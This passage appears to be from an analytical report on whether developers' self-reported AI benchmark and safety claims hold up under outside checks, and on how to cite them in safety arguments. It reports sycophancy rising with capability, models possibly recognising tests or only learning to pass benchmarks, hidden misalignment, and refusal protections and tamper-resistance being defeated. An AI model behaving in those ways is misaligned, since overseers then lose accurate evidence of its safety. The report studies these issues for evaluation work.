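| gpt-oss: limited danger even after hostile retraining | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

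Some of these verdicts need qualification. IQuestLab's "fail" comes from the company's own repeat of the test, not an outsider's. GLM-5.3's "fail" is for the claim that its protections reliably prevent misuse, which is stronger than what Z.ai said. GLM-5.2's coding lead is undecided on held-out questions because the model scored about 2 points below DeepSeek V4 Pro on the private PortBench, well within the margin of error.

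The table has 11 fails and 4 passes, but the cases are not a random sample, so the 27% survival rate they imply is meaningless. The 45 untested cells out of 64 are more informative. Even for claims that attracted a lot of attention, outsiders have usually settled only one of the four checks.

### Estimates for each kind of claim

The estimates below are judgements based on thin evidence. They apply to developers prominent enough that outsiders test their claims, and the survival rate for claims in obscure releases could be much lower.

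| Claim | Check | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a simple public test | An outsider's score is no more than about 5 points lower | About 90%, possibly as low as 55% |
| Capability scores in general | The same, with whatever set-up the outsider uses | 50–75% |
| Any capability score | Held-out questions | No estimate |
| First place or "state of the art" | The lead holds when an outsider tests the rivals too | Half or less |
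| Truthfulness | Any of the four | No estimate |
| Refusal rate | Any of the four | No estimate |
| Resistance to determined attackers or retraining | Attacks that the developer didn't choose | Probably below 25% |

#### Capability

The first estimate is based on nine passes and one failure. The passes are the seven self-reported scores in Epoch AI's comparison and the two that CAISI reproduced, and the failure is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exact 95% confidence interval for nine out of ten runs from 55% to almost 100%. The sample mixes open and closed models and isn't random. Epoch AI mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its scores didn't match, so the true rate may be a little above 90%.

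The range for capability scores in general is 50% to 77%, based on the two patterns that would fit Donahue's average. Reuel and colleagues found 48% agreement, just below that range. All of these figures may be too high for agents. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks came only from developers, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Agent scores also depend most on the set-up, so outsiders might well get different results for many of the scores they haven't yet checked.

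The data don't support a survival rate for claims checked with held-out questions. GSM1k can't provide one because Scale AI ran both tests itself instead of starting from the developers' published claims, and the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier.

#### Rank

Claims about rank should survive less often than claims about scores, since they also depend on rivals' results. On the two language-model leaderboards, about 58% of comparisons between top models passed all three of Oh's checks, which gives a rough upper limit on how often rank claims survive. The rate for first place is probably lower, because the top model has to pass the checks against every close rival. A claim that a model has the highest average on a given day would survive much more often, because Oh's checks are stricter than that.

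A model's lead can depend on who chooses the tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. However, Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results hardly conflict, because 19 to 16 is close to a tie, but a developer could have used the first to claim a lead that the second doesn't support.

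A model's rank can also be wrong because the benchmark questions are faulty. Stanford HAI describes research on such questions, including one where the software rejected "$5.00" because the correct answer was listed as "$5". On one set of uncorrected questions, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom among the models compared, but it rose sharply after the researchers revised them. Some rank claims that fail a check may therefore have been right.

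#### Truthfulness

DeepSeek's claim for R1-0528 is the only specific truthfulness claim in the table of cases, and its verdict is "undecided". Even if it counted as a pass, one success out of one would be compatible with any survival rate from 2.5% to 100%. Until developers define hallucination and publish full counts, many truthfulness claims will be classed as untested.

#### Safeguards

Survival rates are hard to estimate for refusal claims mainly because developers make so few of them. AI News reports that most entries in the 2026 AI Index's table of safety and responsible-AI benchmarks are empty. Only GPT-5.2, a closed model, had a published score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. Outsiders have tested refusals in many open-weight models and often found them weak, but a weak result doesn't count as a failed claim if the developer made no claim about refusals, as with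 GLM-5.2.

Claims to resist attackers or retraining do exist, but no broad claim of this kind in the table has survived a test by outsiders. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two tamper-resistant methods and neither survived, though that result alone would still allow a true survival rate as high as 84%. Most of the added defences in *TamperBench* also failed, and Anthropic's researchers usually got past GLM-5.3's protections. The estimate is therefore below 25%, though researchers may be more likely to publish attacks that work. A narrower claim, such as resistance to a named list of attacks at a stated cost, would probably survive more often.

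## Citing a reported result in a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks an overall claim into narrower claims, gives evidence for each, and relies on assumptions to connect them. A developer's score is one piece of evidence for a narrow claim, and several assumptions usually separate it from the overall claim.

### An argument for deploying Heron-1

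Suppose a chemicals supplier wants Heron-1 to answer customers' questions on its website. The supplier will run the model on its own servers and tolerate at most five seriously harmful answers a year, such as instructions for making a poison. Its safety argument has four steps (the numbers are invented).

1. Customers will make about 1,000 harmful requests a year.
2. Heron-1 refuses 97% of harmful requests, according to its developer, so it will answer about 30.
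3. A guard model blocks 90% of harmful answers, according to its own developer, so about three will reach customers.
4. Three is fewer than five, so Heron-1 is safe enough for the website.

Each step depends on assumptions, and the four checks can test most of them.

| What the supplier assumes | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The developer measured 97% correctly, on the files the supplier will run | Reproduction |
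| The rate holds with the supplier's own prompt, compression and length limits | New set-up |
| The rate holds for requests the developer never had | Held-out questions |
| The rate holds for real customers, who may disguise a request or try again | Changed conditions |
| The guard blocks 90% of the harmful answers Heron-1 gives | Changed conditions, with both models running together |
| Customers will make about 1,000 harmful requests a year | The supplier's own records |
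| Five harmful answers a year is acceptable | No test; this is a judgement about harm |

The developer's score directly supports only the first row. The fifth row is easy to overlook because the supplier just multiplies the two failure rates. A request disguised well enough to get past Heron-1 may also produce an answer that the guard is less likely to block. If the guard blocks only half of those answers, 15 a year will reach customers instead of three.

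The argument also leaves out harm from wrong answers. A customer who innocently asks how to store two chemicals could get a dangerously wrong answer, and a refusal rate doesn't measure how often that happens. The supplier would need a separate sub-claim about truthfulness.

Nor could the developer reuse this argument to justify publishing the weights, since people who download the model can retrain it to stop refusing.

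### Small errors near 100%

A refusal rate that is 5 points too high has very different consequences depending on where it starts.

| Claimed rate, % | True rate, % | Expected failures per 1,000 requests | Actual failures | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 400 | 450 | 1.1 |
| 80 | 75 | 200 | 250 | 1.3 |
| 90 | 85 | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 95 | 90 | 50 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 97 | 92 | 30 | 80 | 2.7 |
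| 99 | 94 | 10 | 60 | 6.0 |

The error adds 50 failures in every row, but it weakens a safety argument more when the reported refusal rate is close to 100%. Anyone relying on a 60% rate must already have planned for hundreds of failures, while someone relying on 99% may have planned for ten. If Heron-1's true rate is 92%, about eight harmful answers a year will reach the supplier's customers, which is over the limit.

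Chance alone could produce an error almost that large. If the developer tested 200 requests and Heron-1 answered six of them, the exact 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%. At the upper limit, more than six harmful answers a year would get past the guard. With 15 failures in 500 requests, the upper limit falls to about 4.9%, just low enough for the supplier. Testing the two models together would take around 5,000 requests, because failures of the whole system should be ten times as rare.

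The supplier could instead discount the reported result to allow for overstatement. The average reporting gap is 5 points, but that figure comes from capability tests and may not apply to safety tests. Refusal scores have extra sources of error, such as graders that miss harmful answers.

It's also unclear how to apply a 5-point gap so close to 100%. Subtracting 5 points from Heron-1's claimed 97% gives a refusal rate of 92%, or eight harmful answers a year. The supplier could instead adjust the odds. A fall from 75% to 70% reduces the odds of success from 3 to 1 to about 2.33 to 1, a factor of 1.29. Heron-1's claimed odds of refusing are 97 to 3, or 32.3 to 1, and dividing them by 1.29 gives about 25 to 1, or a refusal rate of 96.2%. About four harmful answers a year would then reach customers, which is within the limit. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the method, and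 the supplier has no data for choosing between the two. It would do better to measure Heron-1's refusal rate directly.

### Which direction of error is dangerous

Some safety arguments rely on what a model can't do. Suppose Heron-1's developer argues that publishing the weights is safe because the model solves only 8% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer considers anything below 15% harmless. The argument is stronger if the true figure is 5%, but it fails if the true figure is 20% and the developer's test was too weak to show it.

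A test can understate a model's ability if the harness doesn't suit the model, the budget is too small, or the model refuses tasks it could have completed. The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker who can tell when an attack has worked needs only one success. If each attempt independently has an 8% chance of success, ten attempts will produce at least one success 57% of the time.

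The table shows how the dangerous direction depends on the use someone makes of a result.

| Argument | Result it relies on | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry out a cyberattack | Low hacking score | The score is too low |
| The model is good enough to advise patients | High medical score | The score is too high |
| The model rarely misinforms customers | Low hallucination rate | The rate is too low |
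| The model won't help criminals | High refusal rate | The rate is too high |

Inflated capability scores therefore make an inability argument more cautious, while inflated truthfulness and safeguard scores make an argument less safe. An inflated capability score is also dangerous when the argument needs the model to be competent, as in the medical example.

A company may want a high coding score for its advertisements but a low hacking score for its safety report. Applying the usual discount to an understated hacking score would make the error worse, because the model would look even less dangerous. Anyone arguing that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability should instead add a margin to the reported score.

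OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss for harmful purposes gives stronger evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, because the testers were trying to raise its scores on dangerous tasks. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, nevertheless object to how OpenAI used the result, because it compared gpt-oss with existing models, which they call a moving target, and decided to release it without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

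Comparing each new model with the most dangerous one already available has a weakness, because that baseline can rise with each release. If every developer may release a model 5% more dangerous than the baseline, ten such releases in a row raise the danger by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), though no single increase looks large. A fixed limit on dangerous capability would prevent this. The comparison is still a fair way to judge the narrower question of how much one release adds to what attackers can already get.

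### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

An accurate result can still be poor evidence for the sub-claim it is supposed to support. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks labeled as safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K. They then combined the twelve scores into a single capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. Finally, for each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by capability and by safety score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and a negative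 correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
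| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. TruthfulQA therefore ranked these models much as another capability test would have. The negative results are more worrying because more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

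A result can depend more on the scoring rule than on what the test is meant to measure. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Measured directly, calibration error had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, a popular alternative, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, so it also rewards accuracy. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. In the simplest version of the score, where lower is better, the first gets 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) and the second gets about 0.05 (0.95 × 0.05).

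Developers cite such results as safety evidence. The BBQ benchmark tests for bias with ambiguous questions, and its creators included questions whose context makes the answer clear for comparison. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and scores on the clear questions, and report that Google DeepMind had used those scores as a safety metric.

The study covers only 26 models. The rough 95% interval for TruthfulQA's correlation runs from 0.6 to 0.9, but for Discrim-Eval it runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the "low" correlations are much less certain. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The flaw that Turner and Kurzeja later found in TruthfulQA suggests that its correlation may also be high because more capable models are better at spotting which option looks true.

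Results for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 suggest that newer truthfulness tests such as AA-Omniscience can distinguish a model's honesty about what it doesn't know from how much it knows, but two models are too few to show that this holds generally.

A "safety" score that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful in a safety argument. A customer who needs true answers has no reason to care whether they come from general capability or special training. The correlation matters when someone counts a capability score and a "safety" score as two separate pieces of evidence, or cites a rising "safety" score as proof that safety work succeeded. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different problem with the alignment benchmarks that companies report. It is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well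 on the benchmarks.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

Outsiders can check a whole argument as well as the scores in it, as METR has done for Anthropic, whose models are closed. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured as a safety argument. Eight claims support its overall conclusion, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely (which is supported by four sub-claims), and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Another is that the list of threats is sufficient, a claim missing from the chemicals supplier's argument. The section also lists its limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

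Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

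The conclusion still held, but most of its support came from what the model was unable to do. Such support weakens as models become more capable, so Anthropic couldn't safely reuse the argument for the next model.

An earlier review shows even more clearly that a conclusion can be right when the evidence cited for it is poor. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as negative. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the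 model had automated research in a key field.

The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which limited what they could check. Anthropic also had the right to redact or veto their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when companies can veto reviews, readers can't tell whether less favourable ones went unpublished.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers.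 METR could share its conclusions freely, but readers can't fully judge whether the evidence supports them.

Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators too. Open weights would let anyone repeat the tests on the model, but they wouldn't give outsiders the staff surveys or the records of a company's internal monitoring.

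### What the EU's Code of Practice accepts

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one of the few official documents that set rules for safety evidence. According to its chairs' statement in *AI Act Documents*, it is a voluntary way for developers to meet their legal duties under the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The chemicals supplier is a customer, so the chapter wouldn't apply to its argument.

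*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires more than benchmark scores. For each large-scale risk, a developer has to gather general information, evaluate the model, analyze how harm could occur, estimate the risk, and keep monitoring after release. The general information can include past incidents, market analyses and reviews of the training data. Developers may run light automated tests during development, but they have to complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. They can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

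Developers must also have qualified outside evaluators assess the model, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The evaluators should have adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. That version is the right one for an inability argument, because refusals can hide what a model can do.

A developer can go without outside evaluators if it can't find suitable ones after reasonable efforts, or if its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that similarity depends on comparable benchmark performance and other characteristics, such as architecture. A developer usually has that information only about its own models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that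 demonstrates the safety of its largest model and applies similar protections to a smaller one released with it. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer may also not have to publish summaries of the safety documents for a similarly safe model.

The exception is sensible for a smaller model in the same family, but it relies heavily on benchmark scores. If a developer runs the comparison itself and understates the new model's dangerous capabilities, the error could exempt the model from the outside evaluation that would have caught it. The developer should therefore have to pass an equivalence test with a margin fixed beforehand, not just find "no significant difference" from the earlier model. It should also compare each new model with the fully assessed model, rather than with the latest one to qualify by similarity, so that small increases in capability don't accumulate.

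A closed model is a poor reference for the safety of an open-weight model, even when their benchmark scores match, because the closed model's safety may depend on filters and access controls that don't come with downloaded weights.

### Three ways to treat reported results

People who write or review safety arguments can take three broad positions on developers' scores.

Reviewers can reasonably accept self-reported scores if they assume the true scores are somewhat lower. The best reason to accept them is that few scores have been measured independently, so a reviewer who rejects self-reported ones will often have nothing left to use. Developers' scores have also held up well on simple tests. Sometimes the exact size of the reduction doesn't matter. If a supplier's argument still worked with a refusal rate of 80%, it wouldn't matter whether the true rate was 97% or 92%.

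A safety argument that cites a reported result should require independent reproduction. Open weights remove most reasons for skipping it. Running a few hundred short requests costs much less than running an agent benchmark, and it would catch a broken evaluation like the one behind Reflection 70B's scores, or a good score that belongs to a different version of the model. Developers who expect a re-run also have more reason to be careful. But a score from a contaminated or badly graded test can still be reproduced, so once the supplier has the model running, it should spend most of its effort on new requests in its own set-up, which cost little more to run.

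The strongest argument for refusing benchmark evidence for high-stakes claims is that an unsafe model can easily pass. Suppose 99% of safe models pass a safety benchmark, but so do 60% of unsafe ones. If a model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, a pass raises the probability that it is safe from 50% to only 62% (0.99/(0.99 + 0.60)). A fail lowers it to about 2% (0.01/(0.01 + 0.40)). With these invented figures, the benchmark can give a strong reason to stop a release but only a weak reason to go ahead.

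Cotra argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have investigators produce new evidence about specific hypotheses than audit those claims. But companies will make release decisions before the research is done, and expert judgement without measurements can also be wrong.

The choice between these positions should depend on the stakes. Discounting the reported result is enough for a modest claim that would still hold after a large discount. The chemicals supplier is in the middle and needs to make its own measurement, because its conclusion changes if the refusal rate falls from 97% to 94%. For a claim that public weights couldn't help cause a catastrophe, a refusal rate shouldn't count as evidence at all, and a low score on a dangerous task should count only if capable people tried hard to raise it.

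### A checklist for citing a result

1. State the sub-claim that the result supports and the highest failure rate the argument can tolerate.
2. Say whether the dangerous error is a score that is too high or one that is too low, and put the safety margin on that side.
3. Name whoever measured the result, and give the date, the exact weights, the harness and the settings.
4. Give the number of failures and the number of trials as well as the percentage, and use the unfavourable end of the confidence interval.
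5. For each of the four checks, write "pass", "fail", "undecided" or "untested", and say who ran it.
6. List the differences between the test and the planned use, including who will be making the requests and how many times they can try.
7. For a truthfulness or safeguard score, define a failure, name the grader, and report how often people agreed with it.
8. If the argument multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards, test them together.
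9. Recalculate the conclusion with the worst plausible figure. If the conclusion changes, run a better test instead of looking for a smaller discount.
10. If outsiders can download the weights, remove every safeguard they could disable and see whether the argument still works.
11. Say what would reopen the argument, such as a new jailbreak, a change of host or prompt, or better tools for agents.
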